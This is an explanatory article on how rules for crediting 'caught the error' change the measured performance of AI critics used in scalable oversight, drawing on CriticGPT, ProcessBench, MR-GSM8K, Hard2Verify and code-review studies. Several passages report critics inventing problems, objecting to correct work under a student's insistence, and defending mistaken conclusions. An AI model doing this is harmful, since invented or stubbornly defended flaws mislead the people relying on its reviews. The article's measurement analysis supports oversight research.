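# How scoring rules for "caught the error" change conclusions about AI critics

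## What it can mean to catch an error

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and reports what is wrong with it. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, a doctor's note or a scientific paper, produced by a person or another model. An early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it to read answers containing code and comment on the passages that looked faulty. A human reviewer who does the same job is also a critic.

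Evaluators usually summarize a critic's performance as a detection rate, such as "found 70% of the bugs". That rate depends on both how good the critic is and what the evaluator counts as finding a bug. One evaluator gives credit for any warning that the program is faulty, while another requires the critic to identify the faulty line and correctly explain what is wrong with it. The same critiques can therefore earn very different scores, and changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two critics.

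### Why detection rates matter for oversight

People cannot check all AI work unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Review has started to move to AI as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers a company that ordered its developers to double their output. The share of code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

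Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of it. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Either human attention or human ability may therefore run short. Bodkin and colleagues expect attention to run short long before AI output passes expert understanding. Critics are one proposed remedy for both shortages. Another is debate, in which two models argue before a judge.

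Whether critics help people is still partly an open question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, recount a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did alone. But the oversight protocols in *Confirmation bias* (2025) did no better than open consultancy, in which a human judge consults a model that may argue for whichever answer it favours. Either way, someone who lets a critic read in their place is relying on its detection rate. Recchia and colleagues also note that most oversight studies check whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, while far fewer check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found its true flaw.

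### Five rules for giving credit

To measure detection, an evaluator needs work with known flaws. Each known flaw is a reference flaw, and the full list for a piece of work is its answer key. Some evaluators use planted flaws, which are inserted on purpose. In *RepoDebug*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited the parsed structure of real programs to create 22 subtypes of bug. Others use natural flaws, which arose in ordinary work. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses mistakes that models made while solving problems.

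Someone or something must then decide whether a critic's finding corresponds to a flaw in the key. This is the matcher, and it can be a person, a program or another model. Matchers make mistakes of their own, for which statistical corrections exist. What the matcher looks for depends on the rule:

- Under the verdict rule, a critic earns credit for saying that a flawed work is flawed, whatever reason it gives.
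- Under the mention rule, it earns credit if it raises the reference flaw anywhere in the critique, among any number of other complaints.
- Under the location rule, it must point to the right line, step or passage.
- Under the explanation rule, it must say correctly what is wrong and why.
- Under the repair rule, it earns credit if acting on the critique produces a correct work.

Papers use different names for these rules. McAleese and colleagues use "critique-bug inclusion" for a mention rule. *FaithSieve* (2026), which concerns mathematical proofs, uses "binary accuracy" for a rule that scores the verdict and "exact accuracy" for one that requires naming the first wrong step. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of flawed requests to recommendation systems, uses "localization" for an explanation rule, which scores the model from 0 to 2 on whether it states the cause of the problem.

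When a file contains several bugs, a rule that scores location can require a critic to find at least one of them or all of them. Some of the files that Liu and colleagues built contain two to four planted bugs. On these files, the same set of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, located at least one bug in 24.8% of cases and all of them in 0.11%.

Three rates appear throughout the literature. Recall is the share of reference flaws that the critic is credited with finding, so it depends on the rule for giving credit. Precision is the share of the critic's findings that count as real flaws. The false alarm rate is the share of works without flaws that the critic calls flawed.

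### One bug, four critiques

Suppose a Python function meant to return the mean of a list of numbers, `xs`, adds the numbers into `total` and returns `total / (len(xs) - 1)`. The divisor should be `len(xs)`, so for the list [2, 4] the function returns 6 instead of 3. The mistake is believable because subtracting one from the count is correct when estimating a variance from a sample.

Suppose four critics review the function. Critique A contains only the remark that the results may be wrong. Critique B points to the right line but wrongly attributes the error to integer division dropping the fraction; in Python 3, the `/` operator keeps it. Critique C points to the same line and correctly attributes the error to the wrong divisor. Critique D lists eight complaints, one identical to C's and seven false.

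| Critique | Verdict | Mention | Location | Explanation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "results may be wrong" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% or 100% |
| B: right line, wrong reason | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| C: right line, right reason | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D: eight complaints, one of them C's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

Under the verdict rule, all four critiques get the same score. Under the mention rule, C and D each score 1 and A and B score 0, although a lenient matcher might credit B for complaining about the right division. B gets the same score as C and D under the location rule, but the same score as A under the explanation rule.

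C and D score the same under all four rules and differ only in precision. Someone using D's author to check a hundred such functions would read 800 complaints to find 100 bugs, though in a real critique some of the extra complaints may be true but missing from the answer key. Precision can also be high for an uninformative critique. A's single remark is true, so if a matcher accepts it, A gets 100% precision, the same as C and far higher than D.

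Under the repair rule, the result also depends on the person or model that makes the repair. A good programmer given only critique A might run the function on [2, 4] and fix it within a minute. The same programmer given B might change the division operator and still get 6.

Scores on real software change in much the same way. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents reports of 120 real failures in distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) and asked them to name the blocks of code responsible. The agents knew from the start that something had failed, so a verdict rule would have measured nothing. Human annotators had marked the responsible blocks, and the benchmark scores each diagnosis in several ways. Mention here means that the agent's written explanation names the right function.

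| Model | File | Function | Line | Block | Mention | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 59.8% | 58.2% | 72.6% | 83.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 61.8% | 58.9% | 71.8% | 82.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 44.4% | 40.7% | 50.8% | 59.7% | 54.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's score differs by 28 points depending on whether it has to identify the right file or the right lines. GPT-5.5 ranks first on files, Claude Opus 5.5 on functions and lines, and GPT-6 Astra on blocks and mentions. These changes in first place mean little, because the gaps are mostly small and the confidence intervals for block coverage overlap almost entirely. The choice of measure matters more clearly for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came twelfth of thirteen models on block coverage in the common test setup but first on precision.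 It named 1.4 blocks per diagnosis, compared with 3.3 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the rules come apart

A critique can meet a stricter standard for catching an error and still fail a looser one. For example, a critic might explain the divisor bug perfectly but cite the line above it. Jiang and colleagues audited 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had earned no location credit and found that four explained the failure correctly but attributed it to a different point in the code. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete. In a wider sample, two AI reviewers agreed that agents had correctly located 4.5% of the blocks scored as missed. Crediting those blocks would raise block coverage by 2.3 points, so this mismatch accounts for only a small share of the agents' misses.

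Another mismatch arises when evaluators of step-by-step reasoning accept only the first error, as *FaithSieve* and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* do. If a proof first goes wrong at step 4, a critic that correctly explains a separate error at step 7 is scored as missing the location. Where models misplace an error can also depend on its type. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models placed errors from misunderstanding the question much later than they occurred, and errors involving missing or extra variables slightly too early.

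A model may also recognise the type of error without locating it. On files with a planted syntax error, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct subtype 54% of the time and the correct line 11%. Part of the gap may come from difficulty counting lines in a long file, which is a separate skill from recognising the error.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares panels of three AI peer reviewers with human panels on papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI panels picked out 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the human panels did, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms. With the human reviews as the answer key, the AI panels would score nearly twice as high under a rule that gives credit for picking out the same part of the paper as under one that requires the same criticism.

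Finding the right location does not guarantee a repair. In *RGFL* (2026), a study of automated program repair, 21 of the system's patches failed even though it had the right file, code element and line. Jiang and colleagues warn that a patch can also hide a symptom without fixing its cause. A repair that passes its tests is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the flaw.

### What guessing earns

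A critic can score points without any skill. If every work in the test is flawed, a critic that always answers "flawed" scores 100% under the verdict rule. Under the location rule, a critic that picks one of ten steps at random scores 10% on average. If it may name several steps, its average score is the share of steps it names, so naming four of the ten scores 40% and naming all of them scores 100%. The mention rule also favors long critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rises with the number of claims in the critique.

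How often a critic would locate an error by guessing depends on the material. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) uses four sets of medical notes, and the chance that a randomly chosen sentence is the wrong one ranges from 9% to 28% across them. A critic that located the error 30% of the time would be well above chance on the 9% set but close to chance on the 28% set.

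Predictable error positions raise the baseline further. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on student solutions to engineering problems about trusses (frameworks of bars). Each flawed solution contained one planted error, and a model had to reject the work and name the first wrong step. The error was always at step 1 in one set of 163 solutions, and at step 2 in all but three of another set of 52. A critic that always answered "wrong, step 2" would score 94% on the smaller set, where the models averaged 95.7%. Apostolakis and colleagues acknowledge that the location scores are partly guessable. They did not grade the explanations, so their results don't show how often a model named the right step for the wrong reason.

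### Why the test needs sound works

A test made up only of flawed works can't be used to distinguish a good critic from one that objects to everything. If an equal number of sound works is added, the accuracy of a critic that always answers "flawed" falls to 50%, and its false alarm rate is 100%. Some summary scores, such as F1, still make this critic look better than it is. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On this test the critic's recall is 1 and its precision, counted over works, is 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3.

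Zhang and Beheshti avoid this by pairing each flawed note with a correct version that differs by one sentence. A model earns credit for a pair only if it flags the flawed note and clears the correct one. Always answering "flawed" scores zero on this measure, and flipping a coin for each note scores 25%. Thirteen of the fifteen models they tested averaged below 25%. On one English dataset, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest paired scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%. These were open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, well behind the current frontier, and GPT-5 mini reached 42.3% on the same dataset. The low scores may be out of date, but the weakness of F1 comes from how it is calculated, so it remains when newer models are tested.

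The pairs also reveal a problem with location scores. Zhang and Beheshti looked at the pairs in that English dataset where a model had called both notes flawed. On average, in 38% of these pairs, the model cited the altered sentence in the flawed note and the matching sentence in the correct note. An evaluator who saw only the flawed notes would have given those critiques full credit for both verdict and location.

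Current models differ widely in how often they accept correct work. Apostolakis and colleagues also showed their thirteen models correct solutions, along with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash confirmed only 46.5% of these solutions, while Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5%. The two models were less than ten points apart on flawed solutions, which GLM-5.3-Flash rejected while correctly naming the faulty step more than 90% of the time. The student's insistence probably caused some of the false alarms, but we can't tell how many without a run that uses a neutral question.

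False alarms can be hard to spot because critics may give detailed reasons for them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics sometimes objected to correct programs after tracing through the code incorrectly, then defended their conclusion. Such objections recurred on programming problems but were very rare on the ARC questions.

How much false alarms matter also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a flaw, and that a critic flags 90% of the flawed changes and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 45 flawed changes and 190 sound ones, so about four in five of its warnings are false. Testing the critic only on flawed changes would measure the 90% detection rate but miss the false alarms.

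## CriticGPT: did the critique include the known bug?

OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT study used a mention rule as its main measure. Contractors planted a bug in a program, and raters checked whether a critique pointed it out. The models are out of date, but the design is still in use. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores each code review on one known defect, though it also reports the share of comments that are useful. Checking critiques against a planted flaw goes back to an earlier OpenAI experiment on summaries.

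### The 2022 experiment on summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to criticize short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labelers then wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The labelers who saw critiques found 50% more flaws, which is the increase mentioned earlier.

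That figure counts whatever the labelers chose to record. Labelers with help took most of their entries from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. Accepting a plausible but false complaint raised the count as much as accepting a true one. The count also grew with the number of suggestions. In an earlier trial, labelers recorded 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

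Saunders and colleagues therefore ran a stricter check. They had labelers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. The same writers later judged whether other labelers had found the flaw and whether the other criticisms those labelers made were valid.

| Measure on misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
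| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel criticisms per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Help from the model raised the first measure by two thirds and the second by about half. The gain in novel criticisms is small enough to be noise. The share of valid criticisms barely changed, so the headline 50% increase doesn't come from labelers accepting many bad suggestions. But labelers wrote more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

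In the Alignment Forum post *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of Saunders's team called the test with deliberate flaws the cleanest evaluation in their paper. The post's author wrote that the clearest test would be whether critiques made people's judgments of summaries faster and more accurate. Saunders and colleagues had tried something similar by asking labelers to compare answers. Critiques written by people helped, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise.

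### Knowing that an answer is poor and saying why

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can recognize a poor answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Such a model would get credit under the verdict rule but not under the explanation rule.

The measurement compared two ways of choosing between two answers the model wrote to the same question. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used a critique of each answer, with a person judging whether the critique was valid and how serious the problem was. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model may be detecting problems that it doesn't put into words.

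On summaries, the estimates did pick better answers, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI took this as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. But the evidence is mixed, because the gap had the same sign on logic puzzles but reversed on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers suspected that the critiques had an unfair advantage on those two tasks, where a program with access to the right answers threw out false critiques. They also pointed out that an estimate can be right for shallow reasons. For example, a model might recognize a careless labeler's writing style and mark the summary down without finding a flaw in it.

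### How critique-bug inclusion works

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to Python code that ChatGPT had written for users. Their main measure, critique-bug inclusion, works as follows:

1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it during code review.
3. The contractor runs an AI critic on the altered code. If the critic finds the bug in all three of three attempts, the contractor is supposed to try a harder one, although OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.
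4. Contractors compare four critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what wrote them. With the description of the bug in front of them, they rate each critique from 1 (definitely missed the problem) to 7 (definitely included it).

In one example, a function should return `n` separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return `[[]] * n`, which produces `n` references to a single list, so editing one entry changes them all. A critique counts as including the bug if it points this out, whatever else it contains, but not if it only complains about the function's name.

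The rating form had no separate question about the bug's location or whether the explanation was correct, so each rater decided whether to credit a critique that identified the right line but gave the wrong reason.

Contractors also rated whether each critique missed any clear and severe problem (which McAleese and colleagues call comprehensiveness), whether it contained any nitpicks, whether it contained any invented problems, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three. These questions are harder. A rater has to know about every serious bug in the program, including any that nobody has described, to judge comprehensiveness, and has to check every claim to rule out invented problems.

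### Agreement between raters

The best argument for critique-bug inclusion is that different raters gave similar answers. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Raters agreed much more on whether a critique included the known bug than on comprehensiveness, nitpicks or invented problems. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though giving them a description of a known bug increased agreement.

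Known bugs also seem to have helped in training. OpenAI trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors ranked critiques, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model.

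High agreement shows that raters can apply the measure consistently, but the measure covers only a small part of what a reviewer does. Two raters can agree that a critique includes the planted bug while a worse bug, missing from the description, goes unnoticed. The programs were also short, and none were projects with several files. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and 95% were under about 660. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), adds that the work focused on errors that a reviewer can point out in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

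### More claims, more bugs and more inventions

Critique-bug inclusion does not penalize false or trivial comments. Longer critiques caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. Similarly, models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) still credits the CriticGPT study with establishing this tradeoff.

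This matters for the study's best-known comparison, in which both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the contractors' lower catch rate, in order of importance: they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. A mention rule magnifies the effect of the first reason. The contractors' critiques also contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems than either model's.

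OpenAI could even adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques after training. A search procedure made the model begin new comments by quoting further passages of code, and produced 28 candidate critiques for each program. It then chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a number that the researchers set. A higher λ favors longer critiques. Four settings gave averages of about two, three, four and five quoted passages, and the standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that gave four. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but had more spurious claims. Any single detection rate for CriticGPT therefore applies to one setting of λ.

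McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best. They wanted critics to help people produce better training data, so the proper test would have been to collect data at each setting, train a separate model on each batch and compare the results. That was too expensive.

Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT offered a better trade-off than changing λ. They wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT, so a comparison based only on bugs caught would show little reason to include the contractor.

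### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already noticed. These were less severe on average and easier for people to find, partly because OpenAI could not include bugs that every contractor had missed.

The version of CriticGPT without the search procedure missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it. On natural bugs, this version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It had become more cautious and had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. ChatGPT had also had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained with less compute, the same version of CriticGPT was more comprehensive and made fewer false or petty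 claims.

We can't attribute this reversal to the scoring rule alone, because the rating question and the set of bugs both changed. The overall preference ratings are easier to interpret because contractors answered the same question on both sets. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs. So the choice of bugs can change a result substantially even when the scoring rule stays the same. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a later test on hardware designs, also found that using synthetic bugs hid misses by AI reviewers.

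Preference rates are also easy to mistake for detection rates. OpenAI announced that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons, not that assisted people found 60% of the bugs or 60% more bugs. Assisted people did no better on preference than CriticGPT alone, which beat unassisted people in 63% of comparisons, but they invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did.

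### Tests that did not depend on a planted bug

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question of what information a model has but does not express. They trained classifiers, called discriminators, to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critiques contained information that the verdicts lacked, which was the opposite of the pattern on summaries. They concluded that training a discriminator was not a good enough way to find out what information a model has.

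The comparison favors the critics, however. A discriminator had to give one answer, tampered or not, and could be wrong on clean code as well as tampered code. A critic could list several problems and get credit if one of them was the inserted bug. The 54% therefore doesn't show that critics would have given better verdicts, because that also depends on how often they raised serious objections to clean code.

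Another experiment measured people's decisions. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, along with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. False complaints matter in this test because a critic that reports serious faults in both programs gives the contractor little help in choosing between them.

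McAleese and colleagues explained the result differently. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but used only one critique per solution, from an early version of the critic that lacked the search procedure. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger critic could do. But it fits with the answer comparisons of 2022, where model-written critiques also brought no clear gain, and it means that success on inserted bugs is not enough to show that critiques help people make better decisions.

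A more encouraging result came from answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, OpenAI asked contractors to review the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and seeing a critique may have swayed the contractors. Even so, CriticGPT probably found real flaws that people had missed, although about three-quarters of its objections did not lead to a much lower rating.

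### What OpenAI measured when it deployed a reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on all its proposed code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was not suitable for deployment. The new reviewer could search the whole codebase and run the code. Its designers accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision because they expected developers to ignore a reviewer that raised too many false alarms.

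They describe the value of a comment with a formula. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost saved by fixing the problem, V the cost of checking the comment, and F the damage from a false alarm. The expected value is

pS − V − (1 − p)F

which is positive when p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 29% chance of being right. If fixing it would save only 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least 80%. And if it would save less than 10 minutes, the comment is not worth making even when it is certainly correct. Under critique-bug inclusion, by contrast, extra comments can only raise the score.

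When automated checks score a model's code during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept lower precision, meaning more false alarms. They can do this because no developer has to read each warning and the checks can use extra information about the task. They warn against using the same checker both for training and for reviewing code for developers.

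OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) also used a different evaluation. Experienced engineers rated individual review comments for correctness and importance, and found that the specially trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than its predecessor. After deployment, OpenAI found that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This rate is a rough measure of usefulness, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

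To estimate recall, Trębacz and colleagues still needed a list of known problems, so they used issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones. But the test could not show whether any new issues it found when given more time were real.

Answering that question by hand can be slow. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had also rejected comments on their own code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

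## Mathematical solutions: right verdict, right step, right reason

Judging a comment on code is slow because someone has to work out what it means and whether it is true. Criticism of a step-by-step mathematical solution can be checked faster, because the evaluator can number the steps, ask the critic which one is wrong, and have a program compare the critic's number with the answer key.

Most of these tests score only the first wrong step. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of solutions to science and logic problems, explains that this is because it is hard to say whether a later step is itself wrong when it relies on an earlier wrong result.

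### ProcessBench and its F1

Chujie Zheng and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this task, the ProcessBench benchmark, in 2024. The critic receives a problem and a solution whose paragraphs are numbered from 0. It must return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if it finds no error. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and the errors occurred naturally in solutions that models wrote.

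Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the right paragraph, and b the share of sound solutions for which it answers −1. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

This measure differs from the F1 defined earlier. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the benchmark's MATH problems and found a = 58.4% and b = 83.0%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 58.4 × 83.0 / (58.4 + 83.0) = 68.6.

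A critic that always answers −1 has a = 0, and one that objects to every solution has b = 0. Both get an F1 of 0, whereas the usual F1 can be high for a critic that always objects.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so it can rise even when false alarms increase. Zhou and colleagues also gave the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B two prompts, one of which told it to be "as critical as possible". With that prompt, a rose from 14.5% to 18.0% and b fell from 84.2% to 58.4%. F1 rose from 24.7 to 27.5, although the share of sound solutions that the critic failed to clear grew from 16% to 42%. Anyone comparing critics therefore needs both accuracies as well as the F1.

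### MR-GSM8K: three rules on the same solutions

An older benchmark, *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), applied the verdict, location and explanation rules to the same solutions. A small mathematical model wrote 2,999 solutions to grade-school word problems, of which 1,571 were flawed. Annotators recorded the first wrong step in each flawed solution and explained the error. A critic had to give a verdict, a step and a reason. The evaluators checked the reason only if the critic had rejected a flawed solution and named the right step.

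The overall result is the MR-Score:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × A_step + w₃ × A_reason

A_step is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the right step, and A_reason is the share for which it gets both the step and the reason right. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures the verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of sound solutions the critic accepts, TN the number of flawed solutions it rejects, FP the number of flawed solutions it accepts, and FN the number of sound solutions it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing.

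Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models clearly while allowing for the difficulty of each task. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce their published scores. For GPT-4-Turbo, 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 gives 50.5 after rounding.

All the models below are long out of date. Their results are still useful for seeing how scores fall as the rule gets stricter.

| Model | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Right step | Right step and reason | MR-Score |
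|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60.1% | 87.2% | 26.8% | 23.8% | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 11.3% | 98.5% | 32.9% | 18.0% | 22.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3% | 93.8% | 30.6% | 20.3% | 22.6 |

Scores fall most when a critic must name the step containing the error as well as reject the solution. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 92% of the flawed solutions but named the right step in only 49%. The ranking of the models also changes with the scoring rule. Phi-3 rejected more of the flawed solutions than any other model, but only because it rejected nearly every solution. It beat DeepSeek-V2 by six points on location and lost to it by about the same margin on explanation. Rejecting so many solutions may have helped Phi-3 on location, since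 a critic can name the right step by luck only in solutions it rejects.

A separate comparison, in which people judged the reasons, shows the difference between location and explanation more clearly. Claude 2 named the right step in 331 flawed solutions, and a version of Llama 2 70B that Zeng and colleagues had trained on diagnoses of errors did so in 327, so the two were practically tied under the location rule. But people accepted 185 of Claude 2's reasons and only 99 of Llama 2's.

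### Hard2Verify: steps, responses and first errors

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses recent olympiad-level problems, most of which call for a proof, rather than school arithmetic. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 responses, and annotators, most with graduate degrees, marked all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error. The published percentages imply that 42 responses were sound and 158 were flawed.

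The benchmark scores critics on every step, on the whole response and on the first error. A critic counts as accepting a response only if it accepts every step. Pandit and colleagues asked critics directly for the number of the first wrong step, as ProcessBench does, and also worked it out from their verdicts on all the steps. The second method allows a cleaner comparison because it applies a different rule to the same answers. Each score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound and on flawed items.

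| Critic | Every step | Whole response | First error, asked directly | First error, from step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |

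GPT-5 ranks first of the 29 critics under every scoring rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second when scored on steps or on whole responses. When scored on finding the first error, it falls to sixth if asked for that error directly and to fourth if the same answers are rescored. The fall to fourth is weak evidence of which critic is better, because only two points separate second place from fourth, and judging one more sound response correctly raises accuracy on sound responses by 2.4 points.

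Gemini's lead over gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, disappears when critics must also locate the first error. Gemini rejected 90.5% of the flawed responses and gpt-oss-120B rejected 79.7%, but each correctly located the first error in 51.3%. Under the same change, GPT-5 fell from 93.7% to 67.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.9% to 24.1%. These location figures follow from the balanced accuracy that Pandit and colleagues report, which is the unweighted average of accuracy on sound and on flawed responses.

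The gap was far wider for some process reward models, which give each step a numerical score instead of writing a critique. One of them, Skywork-PRM-7B, rejected 95.9% of flawed responses but found the first wrong step in only 5.5%. It accepted only 17.6% of sound responses, so its high detection rate came largely from rejecting most responses, whether sound or flawed.

Scoring every step can be more forgiving than scoring only the first error. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step relies on the mistake. A critic that accepts steps 1 to 4 and rejects the rest is right about nine of the ten steps and right that the proof is flawed, but it gets no credit for finding the first error because it places that error at step 5.

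The choice of average also affects the score. When asked directly for the first error, Llama 3.3 70B correctly accepted 97.6% of the sound responses and named the right step in 1.3% of the flawed ones. The simple average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 49.4%, but their harmonic mean was 2.5. The same model had scored 58 on ProcessBench.

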